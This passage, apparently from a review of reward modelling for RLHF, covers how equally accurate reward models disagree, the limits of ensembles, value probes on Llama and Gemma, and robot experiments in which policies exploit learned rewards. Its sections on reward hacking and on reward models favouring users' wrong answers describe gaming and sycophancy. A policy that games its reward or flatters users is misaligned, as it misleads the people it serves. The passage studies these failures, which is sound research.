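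Equal accuracy only loosely limits how often two reward models can disagree. When they rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, exactly one of them matches the person's choice. If each is right on 71.4 per cent of pairs, each is wrong on 28.6 per cent, so they could disagree on between 0 and 57.2 per cent of pairs. If each is right on 95 per cent, they could disagree on at most 10 per cent. These limits apply only to pairs like those in the test.

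### Models that differ only in their random seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues provide the cleanest test, because their models had the same design, the same preference data and nearly the same accuracy. Besides the reward models for a digital assistant, they trained 25 models of each size on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They again fine-tuned each pretrained copy five times, using a different seed each time. They then noted which of 16 summaries of the same post each reward model scored highest.

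| Parameters | Held-out accuracy | Same top summary, different pretrained copies | Same top summary, shared copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 45% | 70% |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 39% | 65% |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 40% | 57% |

Two models picking at random would agree 6 per cent of the time. The largest models agreed far more often than that, but two of them built on different copies still picked different summaries 60 per cent of the time. Even two built on the same copy, which differed only in their fine-tuning seed, picked different summaries 43 per cent of the time. Larger models were more accurate but did not agree with each other more often.

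Reward models can pick different summaries without valuing different things, because sixteen summaries of one post may include several of about equal quality, and a tiny difference in score can then change the winner. The scores better indicate how serious the disagreement was. On average, a large model scored its top pick 1.78 points above a random summary. The gap was 1.58 points when scored by models built on the same pretrained copy, and 1.35 when scored by models built on other copies. About three-quarters of the apparent gain therefore remained when an independently pretrained model did the scoring.

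The disagreement grew when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against one of the reward models. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries of each post from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The pairs agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and models from different copies agreed less than models from the same copy. Distribution shift during training probably caused the growing disagreement.

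### What averaging several models repairs

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues combined reward models into groups of five, called ensembles, and used them to pick the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model then judged whether the pick was better than an ordinary summary from the same policy. Picks by a single 3-billion-parameter model won 85.3 per cent of the time. Picks by ensembles won 87.3 per cent of the time when all five models started from the same pretrained copy, and 90.0 per cent when each started from a different one. The larger model was trained on the same preference data and could share the smaller models' errors, but judgements by a separate language model, PaLM 2, also favoured the ensembles.

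Combining scores from different reward models requires a common scale, which preference data do not provide. Each model's scores for a prompt include an unknown constant, so one model might score every answer to that prompt 5 points higher than another model. The median or lowest of their scores would then depend partly on these constants. Eisenstein and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity by adding a small penalty during fitting that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

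Ensembles reduced the damage from training too hard against a reward model but did not prevent it. With the smallest reward models and the weakest KL penalty, the judge's scores for the resulting summaries averaged −1.78 when training used a single reward model and −0.82 when it used an ensemble built from five copies. With a penalty ten times as strong, the averages were −0.40 and −0.37.

Averaging could not remove errors that the models shared. In the preference data for the assistant, about 8 per cent of both chosen and rejected replies were lists, so people had shown no obvious preference for lists. Yet training with an ensemble as the reward raised the share to about half, and so did training with any one of three of its five members. Training with an ensemble also doubled the length of summaries.

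Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show how shared errors limit an ensemble. If $J$ models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces it only to 0.77, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it only to 0.71.

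They also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the models' scores alone. If five models all give lists an extra point, either lists really are a point better or all five models overrate them, and the scores are the same in both cases. To tell which is true, a developer needs outside evidence, such as fresh human judgements or a way to check answers directly.

In one of their tests, a panel of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. They measured errors against another learned model, whose own noise looks like an error the panel shares, so the true figure may be higher. A test on school mathematics problems gave them a firmer standard, because they could check the answers. Given 32 attempts at each problem, five reward models together picked a correct answer on 10 per cent of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single model. A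 perfect judge would have managed about 37 per cent, because the other problems had no correct attempt.

### Scoring every one-word answer

A preference for one Reddit summary over another reveals little about values in the ordinary sense. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for differences that are easier to interpret. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma about 256,000, few enough for a reward model to score every one as a complete answer to a question, such as the earlier one about the greatest thing ever. Scoring every token guarantees finding the highest-scoring one-token answer.

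The 2026 study by Christian and colleagues used these scores to measure values, with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, and includes words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". The other covers communion, or relationships with other people, and includes words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers gave ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, 54 differently worded prompts asking for the best or worst thing. They then compared the typical rank of the words from each list.

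When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that gave certain words high scores regardless of the question would have shown no reversal. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is medium by the usual standards of psychology.

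But the two families differed less than the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" suggests, because communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

Christian and colleagues also found the same split in the base models, before any training on preference data. Llama gave agency words relatively high probabilities as answers, and Gemma did the same for communion words. To find the words on which the two differ most, the researchers treated Llama as if it were a version of Gemma that someone had trained to maximise a reward, and worked backwards to the reward, much as DPO does. The basic quantity is $\log q - \log p$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to a word. This can be large for junk that neither model would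 ever write. A symbol with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion gets 6.9. They therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

On this measure, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between a Llama and a Gemma model, and the gap tended to grow with model size. So the difference between the reward models probably came from the base models.

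### The same preferences on different base models

The ten public models came from several developers and differ in training data and methods as well as in base model. Christian and colleagues therefore trained two of their own, one from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained both on the same preferences with the same settings, and repeated the word test after every 1,000 training steps.

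During training on 77,000 preferences from a public dataset, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed as the Gemma model came to score words such as "choice" more highly and the Llama model came to score words such as "families" more highly. About a third of the way through, the rankings settled and the gap stopped shrinking. The researchers then trained pairs of models on between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences from another dataset and concluded that removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 or more.

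That figure is only a rough guide. In the second dataset, the two largest amounts were 53,000 and 106,000 preferences, so the threshold could lie anywhere between them. The researchers also fixed the random seeds, and Eisenstein and colleagues had found that changing only the fine-tuning seed can alter which answers a reward model ranks first. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, but the extra steps probably do not explain the smaller gap, because training longer on the 77,000 preferences had stopped helping.

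The gap between Llama and Gemma therefore seems to have persisted mostly because the smaller datasets had too few preferences, not because such preferences can't determine these words' scores. That explanation is harder to apply to a model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. It ranked communion words even higher than the Gemma model did, and its gap with Llama did not narrow with the 77,000 preferences. The gap remained after more than 100,000, but nobody knows whether ten times as many would have closed it.

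Another pair of reward models, built by a different team on Llama and Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Large datasets might still narrow the gap under a different method, because that team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which could also preserve its leanings. Christian and colleagues may have preserved some of the base model too, since they used a common shortcut, training small added matrices and leaving the original parameters unchanged. So neither result shows how large the gap would be if developers retrained every parameter in the ordinary way.

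### Were the compared models equally accurate?

Roberts and Pashler's argument concerns theories that fit equally well. If one reward model predicts people's choices better than another, a developer has a reason to prefer it, and a difference in values between them is less troubling. The ten public models were not matched for fit. Christian and colleagues took them from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a public test of whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The models ranked from 3rd to 40th, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists scores for six of them, ranging from 88.5 to 94.4 per cent. The pair in the "Love" and "Freedom" example ranked 40th and 23rd.

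Christian and colleagues report word rankings but no held-out accuracy for the models they trained themselves. Their controlled experiment is therefore good evidence that the base model affects a reward model's values when the preference data are the same, but only indirect evidence about models that fit equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues did match accuracy, but they tested the models on summaries and assistant replies, so they did not show whether the models differed on values like freedom and love.

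Some public models come closer to combining the two. The Chinese developer Skywork built reward models on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, and *AdaJudge* (2026) reports that the first versions shared their training data and objective. These versions averaged 70.1 and 70.5 per cent across the seven benchmarks in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. But the Llama model was 3.3 points ahead on RM-Bench, which penalises models that are swayed by style, and the Gemma model was 3.2 points ahead on another benchmark. The two models therefore had different strengths despite nearly equal averages, although their difference in size may explain some of this. The updated versions, both among the ten in the word test, scored 93.1 and 94.3 per cent on RewardBench.

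The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues included no closely matched pair of models from different families, which is the case that matters for the critique. All the models within three places of each other on the leaderboard belonged to the same family. This limits a result that seems to count against the critique. When the study compared how similarly each pair of its ten models ranked all the tokens, closeness on the leaderboard had a coefficient of 0.69, and sharing a base model had one of only 0.05. Taken at face value, this means that models of similar accuracy have similar values whatever they are built on.

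### What a one-word answer can reveal

The word test can show that two models differ, but not which is closer to what people value. To find that out, someone would have to ask people to choose between such words, and they might well disagree.

The scores also reflect things other than values. The Llama model in the example gave "freedom" 3.36 points and "love" 2.28, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would choose "freedom" 75 per cent of the time. Writing "LOVE" in capitals raised its score to 3.25, almost as high as "freedom", which lowers the prediction to 53 per cent. Both models in the example also gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words often appear in the rejected answers of preference data. If so, the low scores are by-products of training the models to reject hateful text.

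Ordinary preference data consist mostly of longer answers, so the models were probably extrapolating when they scored single words. This makes the test useful for finding differences that held-out accuracy would miss, but those differences may be smaller in the answers a chatbot normally gives. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns when they searched for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens, though even these are far shorter than a typical reply.

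### Flattery, confidence and stereotypes

Newer work finds that the base model also matters in more practical tests. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared three of Skywork's second-generation reward models, trained the same way on different base models. They took questions that each model could judge correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama then favoured the user's wrong answer 31 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the one built on a Qwen model of the same size. The rate was 43 per cent for the one built on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, so size made more difference than model family.

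In another test, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each model's preferred answer and checked which version scored highest. Ideally, the confident version would score highest only when the answer was correct. The correlation between the confidence level a model favoured and the correctness of the answer was 0.35 for the Llama model and 0.18 for the larger Qwen model.

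These two models were not equally accurate either. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, gives the Llama model 84.1 per cent and the Qwen model 78.4. A developer who chose by accuracy alone would have picked the Llama model, which was better at matching confidence to correctness but worse at resisting a user's mistake.

Fein and colleagues also found errors that all five models in their study shared, whatever they were built on. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it sounded certain than when it began with an admission of doubt, so averaging their scores would not remove the error. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes careful selection of preference data as the industry's usual remedy for biases of style, but this can overcorrect. Several newer models trained on data chosen to remove a bias towards long answers favoured short wrong answers over long correct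 ones.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared scores on RewardBench with social stereotyping in 24 models. Higher-scoring models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.52. For gender the correlation was −0.37, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. Accuracy therefore helped predict some values but not others. But the models were trained on different preference data, so the study cannot separate the effect of the base model from that of the data.

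Ghazaryan and Dönmez also warn against reading values directly from scores. Of the five models they studied closely, one with 70 billion parameters had the highest RewardBench score. When they paired acceptable and unacceptable actions under a generic prompt, this model gave the acceptable action the higher score only 39 per cent of the time. After they rewrote the prompt to specify the kind of answer they wanted, it was right 99.6 per cent of the time. They conclude that the test's format caused the earlier result, which should not count as a difference in ethical judgement. Christian and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by using 54 wordings, but every one asked for a single word.

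## Whether accuracy on unseen choices predicts good behaviour after training

Equally accurate reward models often disagree about unfamiliar answers. This disagreement matters in practice if it changes what a policy learns. Testing whether it does requires a standard of good behaviour that doesn't depend on the reward model. In a simulation, researchers can write the true reward function, generate choices from it and fit a reward model to those choices. They can then train a policy on the reward model and judge it by the true function. Tien, He and colleagues did this for three robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). In all three, the reward model predicted unseen choices very well, but the policy did much worse than it should have.

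### Three robots with a known goal

In the reaching task, a jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In the feeding task, a robot spoons food into a patient's mouth, and in the itch task it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy for each task and added varying amounts of random movement to produce a mixture of good and bad attempts. They then paired the attempts and used the true reward to label which one in each pair was better. Each reward model learned from 52,326 of these comparisons and was tested on comparisons from a separate set of attempts.

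| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models were about as accurate on the test comparisons as on their training data, so overfitting cannot explain these failures. Poor optimisation cannot explain them either, because the training algorithm found behaviour that scored well. The reaching model gave the failing policy an average score of 45.0 and the successful one only 3.4. The feeding and itch models also scored the worse policy higher.

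The feeding failure arose because the spoon approached from in front of the patient's face in most of the recorded attempts. The reward model could therefore predict the choices from the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. Suppose the true score is minus the plain distance and the learned score is minus the signed distance. Both scores are −20 for a spoon 20 centimetres in front of the mouth and 0 for a spoon at the mouth. But for a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the true score is −10 and the learned score is +10. Training on the learned score moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

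In the reaching task, the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach when the arm wasn't spinning. But in the training data, attempts with a high reward also tended to have slightly faster joints, and the model had given speed a small positive weight. A small weight hardly affects predictions about ordinary attempts. If the weight is 0.01 and speeds stay below 10, speed adds at most 0.1 to the score. At a speed of 1,000 it adds 10, which may be more than reaching the target could add.

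### Irrelevant features, noisy choices and missing information

The true reward for reaching depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of moving. When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input, the policy improved greatly. Its performance fell almost in proportion to the number of these irrelevant features they left in. Removing irrelevant features did not help with feeding, because the misleading feature there was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the model needs.

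Noise in the choices also harmed the policies more than it lowered the reward models' accuracy. In one experiment, a simulated judge chose between attempts with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model, instead of always picking the better one. The resulting reward model was at least as accurate on the test comparisons as one fitted to perfect choices, but the policy trained with it was far worse. The theoretical advantage of noisy choices over perfect ones depends on unlimited data and a model that recovers the true function, and the experiment met neither condition. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out choices led to worse policies than models with 98.5 per cent accuracy that had learned from less data.

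A reward model can also lack information that the judge had. In a further feeding experiment, the reward model's input included the spoon but not the food. The policy trained with it brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded in only 4 per cent of trials. When the input included the food, the policy succeeded in 97 per cent. The figure in the main experiment was 60 per cent, so results for this task varied a good deal between set-ups.

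Tien and colleagues added a KL penalty to limit departures from familiar behaviour, but performance got worse. They used a second network to estimate how far the robot's behaviour had moved, and the policy learned to exploit that network's errors too. This failure may not carry over to language models, because their developers can calculate the penalty from the model's own probabilities.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, planted misleading features in six small grid worlds. In some of these, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. The recorded attempts that go straight to the goal end with the agent standing still, so still water predicts success. A reward model that values still water will reward an agent for stopping anywhere. Whether a reward model learned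 the planted feature depended partly on the random seed. In a world with a strip of lava, some did and others did not, so returns from ordinary training varied widely, averaging 8.7 over five seeds with a standard deviation of 12.8. A method that chose the most informative attempts to compare, and arranged them in a complete ranking, averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. The statistical evidence for an improvement across the six worlds was modest.

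Tien and colleagues used simulated judges and small networks, which differ greatly from people and chatbots. They also collected all their comparisons before training the policy, whereas developers often collect more during training. Their experiments show that a policy can behave very badly even when its reward model has high held-out accuracy, but not how often this happens with language models.

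### Equally accurate reward models for chatbots

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the name "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the policy it produces. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a large one. They compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing an answer:

| Benchmark | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy of RRM-32B |
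|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |

They then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction-following and general ability, but the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same tests.

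Lai and colleagues traced the difference to the reasons the models gave for their verdicts. Suppose someone writes that a presentation went terribly, and one reply is kind while the other is clinical. A reward model may pick the kind reply because it contains a bulleted list. The verdict is correct, but a policy trained on such verdicts will learn to write lists. On HelpSteer3, 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them.

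Across all the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy correlated with the quality of the policy at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of verdicts that were correct for the right reasons correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96. But there were few reward models, and the collapsed policy strongly affected these figures. When the reward model behind that policy is excluded, the results they list for the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for correct reasons. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide among the reward models that worked, but it did not predict the collapse, which is the failure a developer would most want to foresee.

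*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a less dramatic case. Its reward models, called POLAR, score an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. A POLAR model first learns to recognise whether two texts came from the same language model, and then learns from human rankings. The versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted human preferences about equally well, and were only 1.3 percentage points apart on science and mathematics questions. Yet training Llama 3.1 8B with the smaller version raised its average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 52.7, while training it with the larger version raised the average to 56.3.

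This was the most extreme of four cases. With the other three language models, the larger version's advantage was between 0.6 and 1.9 points. The effect of the initial training stage was more consistent. Reward models trained without this stage remained competitive at predicting preferences, but policies trained with them scored 2 to 3 points lower.

### Thirteen reward models and four language models

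Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four language models, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against 13 reward models, and repeated every pairing three times. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, both to label the better answer in each test pair and to score the language models' answers before and after training.

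Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs that used the policies' own training prompts and on pairs from RewardBench 2. With the training prompts, the rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With the RewardBench 2 pairs, accuracy predicted the gain much less well, and the correlation was negative. The benchmark's prompts differ from the training prompts, so a reward model may do well on one set and badly on the other. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had also found only a weak relationship between accuracy and policy regret, and had suggested that different prompts could weaken it further.

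No single accuracy figure could have predicted the results, because the same reward model improved one language model and made another worse. The small reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward was 82.8 per cent accurate on the training prompts, the sixth best of the 13. For the language model OLMo, it produced the largest gain of all, 0.281 points of true reward. For the smaller of two Llama models, it produced a loss of 1.945 points, while each of the other 12 reward models produced a gain.

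However, low correlations can make accuracy look less useful than it is. Many of the 13 reward models produced similar gains, so small differences could reorder them. A developer who always chose the reward model that was most accurate on the training prompts would have obtained between 74 and 97 per cent of the largest available gain, depending on the language model. Choosing by accuracy on the RewardBench 2 pairs would have obtained between 72 and 94 per cent. Neither rule would have picked the reward model that damaged Llama so badly.

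The study's true reward, ArmoRM, is itself a learned model and makes errors. Shang and colleagues found similar patterns when they replaced it with another reward model, and when they used a GPT model to judge the policies' answers.

### Why some errors help

Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad. Shang and colleagues argue that the effect of an error depends on how likely the policy is to give the answer in question. They analyse policy gradient methods, the usual algorithms for RLHF, in a simplified setting with one prompt and answers that share no features. Each answer has a number $s(y)$, and its probability $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{s(y)}$. Training changes this number at the rate

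$$\frac{d\,s(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $r(y)$ is the answer's score and $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's current answers. An answer therefore gains strength if it scores above average, and gains it faster if it is already common.

One of their simulations has an excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and three bad ones worth −1 each. The policy initially gives the excellent answer 5 per cent of the time, the mediocre one 50 per cent and the bad ones 45 per cent in total. The average score is 0, so $s$ grows at $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ for the excellent answer and at $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ for the mediocre one. Because $s$ grows eight times as fast for the mediocre answer, the excellent answer's probability falls at first. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the average score is close to 0.8 and training nearly stalls.

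Now suppose a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer −1, so the average score falls to −0.9. The excellent answer's $s$ then grows at $0.05 \times 1.9 = 0.095$ while every other answer's $s$ shrinks, so the policy moves straight towards the excellent answer. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save any amount of training time if the excellent answer starts out rare enough. The opposite error, a middling score for a common but bad answer, can delay training in the same way, even if the policy eventually recovers.

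Other errors make little difference. If the reward model scores a bad answer too high but still below the average, the answer will usually not become more common. Errors about very rare answers also have little effect at first. In the earlier example, the bomb instructions with cat emojis score 10 but start out as one answer in a thousand, while the polite refusal scores 4 and starts at 60 per cent. By the formula, the refusal at first gains strength 70 times as fast as the instructions.

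This differs from the theorems of Fluri and colleagues, in which rare answers cause the worst failures, because the two results cover different amounts of training. Fluri and colleagues consider a policy that has reached the optimum, where a chatbot trained with no penalty would give the instructions every time. The guarantee of Shang and colleagues covers a fixed amount of training, and it applies only to answers whose probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time.

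They used the analysis to build a modified accuracy measure that ignores a misranking if the worse answer still scores below the average of the policy's own answers. This measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, though its correlation with the gain also stayed below 0.4. Weighting pairs by how likely the policy was to produce them did not consistently help.

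The same reasoning applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues asked a language model to satisfy two constraints in each answer, one much easier for it than the other. When they gave half a point for each constraint, the model learned only the easier one. When they gave a point only for satisfying both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Both schemes tended to work when the two constraints were similarly difficult.

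### When accuracy is informative

Higher accuracy does lead to better policies in some experiments. *RoboReward* (2026) trained vision-language models to predict a simulator's rewards from videos of robot episodes. The models' accuracy on held-out episodes correlated strongly with how well a robot learned from them. This is consistent with the failures that Tien and colleagues found, since accuracy can help on average while some highly accurate reward models still fail.

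Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, found a weaker version of the same pattern in four simulated control tasks, including a walking robot and a car merging on to a motorway. Their method ranks comparisons by strength of preference and fits a reward model to both the ranking and the choices. They measured strength by the difference in true reward between the two attempts being compared. With 5,000 comparisons per task, the method generally produced more accurate reward models and better policies than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. But they ran each setting only five times, and the differences were often within the margin of error. The better policies also may not be due to accuracy, because information about strength improves the size of the gaps between scores, which affects training but isn't measured by accuracy.

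How well accuracy predicts behaviour clearly depends on how hard the developer optimises against the score. *RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the answers picked, across 113 reward models that each chose the best of 16 answers from an unchanged language model. Picking from a few samples limits the damage from a rare error. If the chatbot gives the cat-emoji instructions once in a thousand answers, they will be picked from a set of 16 only 1.6 per cent of the time, however high they score.

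The relationship was much weaker when the same team trained a policy against 17 of the reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. These results may also be better than a developer should expect, because the team reported the best version of each policy from any point in training. A developer can identify that version only with a separate, trustworthy test of quality.

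*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a closer link when language models were trained with DPO. Of the measures it compared, accuracy on individual human choices best predicted how people rated the trained models. The training used a fixed set of answers, so the models had less opportunity to discover answers that the reward models overrated. The study also found signs that a reward model's score in its weakest subject predicts these ratings better than its average score does, which makes sense if training exploits the reward model's weaknesses.

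The weaknesses in a reward model that a policy can reach depend on where the policy starts. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because they came from a different base model or had learned from different prompts. Even a reward model built on a model closely related to the policy could do badly. *RewardBench 2* concludes that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF, and advises developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the model itself. "Necessary" may be too strong, because the reward model with the lowest RewardBench 2 score in the study by Shang and colleagues, 30.6, produced the second-largest gain for two of the four language models.

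Accuracy is most informative when the test pairs resemble what the reward model will score during RLHF. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* identifies these as the policy's own answers to the training prompts. In the reaching task, the reward model was 96.6 per cent accurate on ordinary attempts, but a test on the trained policy's own behaviour would have exposed the problem. The model gave the spinning arm an average score of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, which suggests that it would have ranked the spinning arm higher in most pairs of the two.

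## Whether people choose the way reward models assume

In the robot experiments of Tien and colleagues, a program compared two attempts by adding up the true reward in each, exactly as the reward models assumed judges do. People may compare attempts differently. If they do, a reward model can fit their choices closely and still be wrong about what they value.

### Two accounts of what people compare

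When a task takes many steps, researchers often show people short clips of behaviour, called segments, and ask which is better. The usual choice model is the partial-return model. It assumes that people add up the reward inside each segment and tend to choose the larger total:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in A} r_t - \sum_{t \in B} r_t\Big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with totals in place of single scores. *SP3O* (2026) reports that most existing work assumes it.

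Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge the decisions in a segment instead. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that anyone could expect to collect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the most that anyone could expect after first taking action $a$. The gap between them is what the action gives up. The regret of a segment is the sum of these gaps, and people tend to choose the segment with less of it:

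$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_{t \in A}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big], \qquad P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big).$$

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people choose each half the time. The first clip leaves the robot three steps from the goal, where it can still finish with −5, the best possible score. The second leaves it seven steps away, where it can do no better than −9. The regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret-based model predicts that people choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

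The two models also treat luck differently. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high total, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision, because $Q^*$ averages over all possible draws.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game. A van moves around a grid of 100 cells, losing 1 or 2 points per move depending on the road surface. It gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. Coins add a point and roadblocks subtract one. The instructions expressed the points as dollars, and participants drove the van themselves before judging 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

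They measured each model's average loss (the negative average log-likelihood) on choices left out of the fitting. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The partial-return model scored 0.62, which means it gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 54 per cent. The regret-based model scored 0.57, or about 57 per cent.

This is a comparison of fits, which Roberts and Pashler distrusted, but it avoids several of their objections. The researchers already knew the rewards, so each model had only one adjustable number, the scale of the rewards, and greater flexibility probably doesn't explain the difference in fit. The study also included a test that the partial-return model could plausibly have passed. The model predicts that among pairs with the same difference in total reward, the segments' start and end positions have no further effect on choices. But in the two groups of pairs large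 enough to test, people were more likely to choose a segment when it improved the van's position more, with correlations of at least 0.3.

The result is good evidence against the partial-return model, but weaker evidence for the regret model. A person who looked only at whether the van had got closer to its destination would produce a similar correlation without considering regret. A loss of 0.57 is also not far below the loss from guessing, and the study does not show how much of the remaining loss comes from inconsistency in people's choices that no model could predict.

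Knox and colleagues tested more than fit. They also learned reward functions from the choices and checked how well the resulting policies played the game. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret-based model led to nearly perfect play more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to nearly perfect play, though the regret-based one usually scored slightly higher. The researchers had collected some of the data to help the partial-return model, and without those data its policies did worse than a van moving at random. But the participants were pursuing a goal that the instructions had given them. The experiment therefore shows how people turn a known goal into choices, but it is weaker evidence of how they express values of their own.

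### How "finish quickly" can become "never finish"

The two models also differ in what unlimited data would identify. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the robot that loses 1 point per step gains 1 instead. In any comparison between two segments of three steps, both totals rise by 6, so the difference between them stays the same, and so do the choices that the partial-return model predicts. But the best policy changes from reaching the goal as fast as possible to staying away from it forever.

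Adding a constant is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long, and researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length. Skalse and colleagues instead avoided the problem by allowing comparisons between a step and nothing happening at all. A similar remedy is to let segments run on after the task has ended, with a reward of zero for each idle step. Under the original reward function, a three-step segment that finishes the task on its first step totals −1, and one that wanders throughout totals −3. Under the altered function, the totals are 1 and 3, so the predicted preference reverses and researchers can use the data to tell the two functions apart.

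The regret-based model does not need this remedy. If each step earns 1 point and rewards count 0.9 times as much for each step of delay, wandering forever is worth 10 points and finishing now is worth 1. The finishing move has a regret of 9, so the model predicts that people will avoid it. When each step loses a point instead, the same move has a regret of 0.

Knox and colleagues give two more cases in which the partial-return model fails. In one, a judge compares totals without error, so the judge's choices reveal only the order of the totals. Suppose a gamble wins $w$ points half the time and loses 10 otherwise, while a safe option gives 0. The order is the same whether $w$ is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only at 11. A judge who compares regret reveals the better decision by ranking both outcomes of the gamble above the safe option when $w$ is 11 and below it when $w$ is 9.

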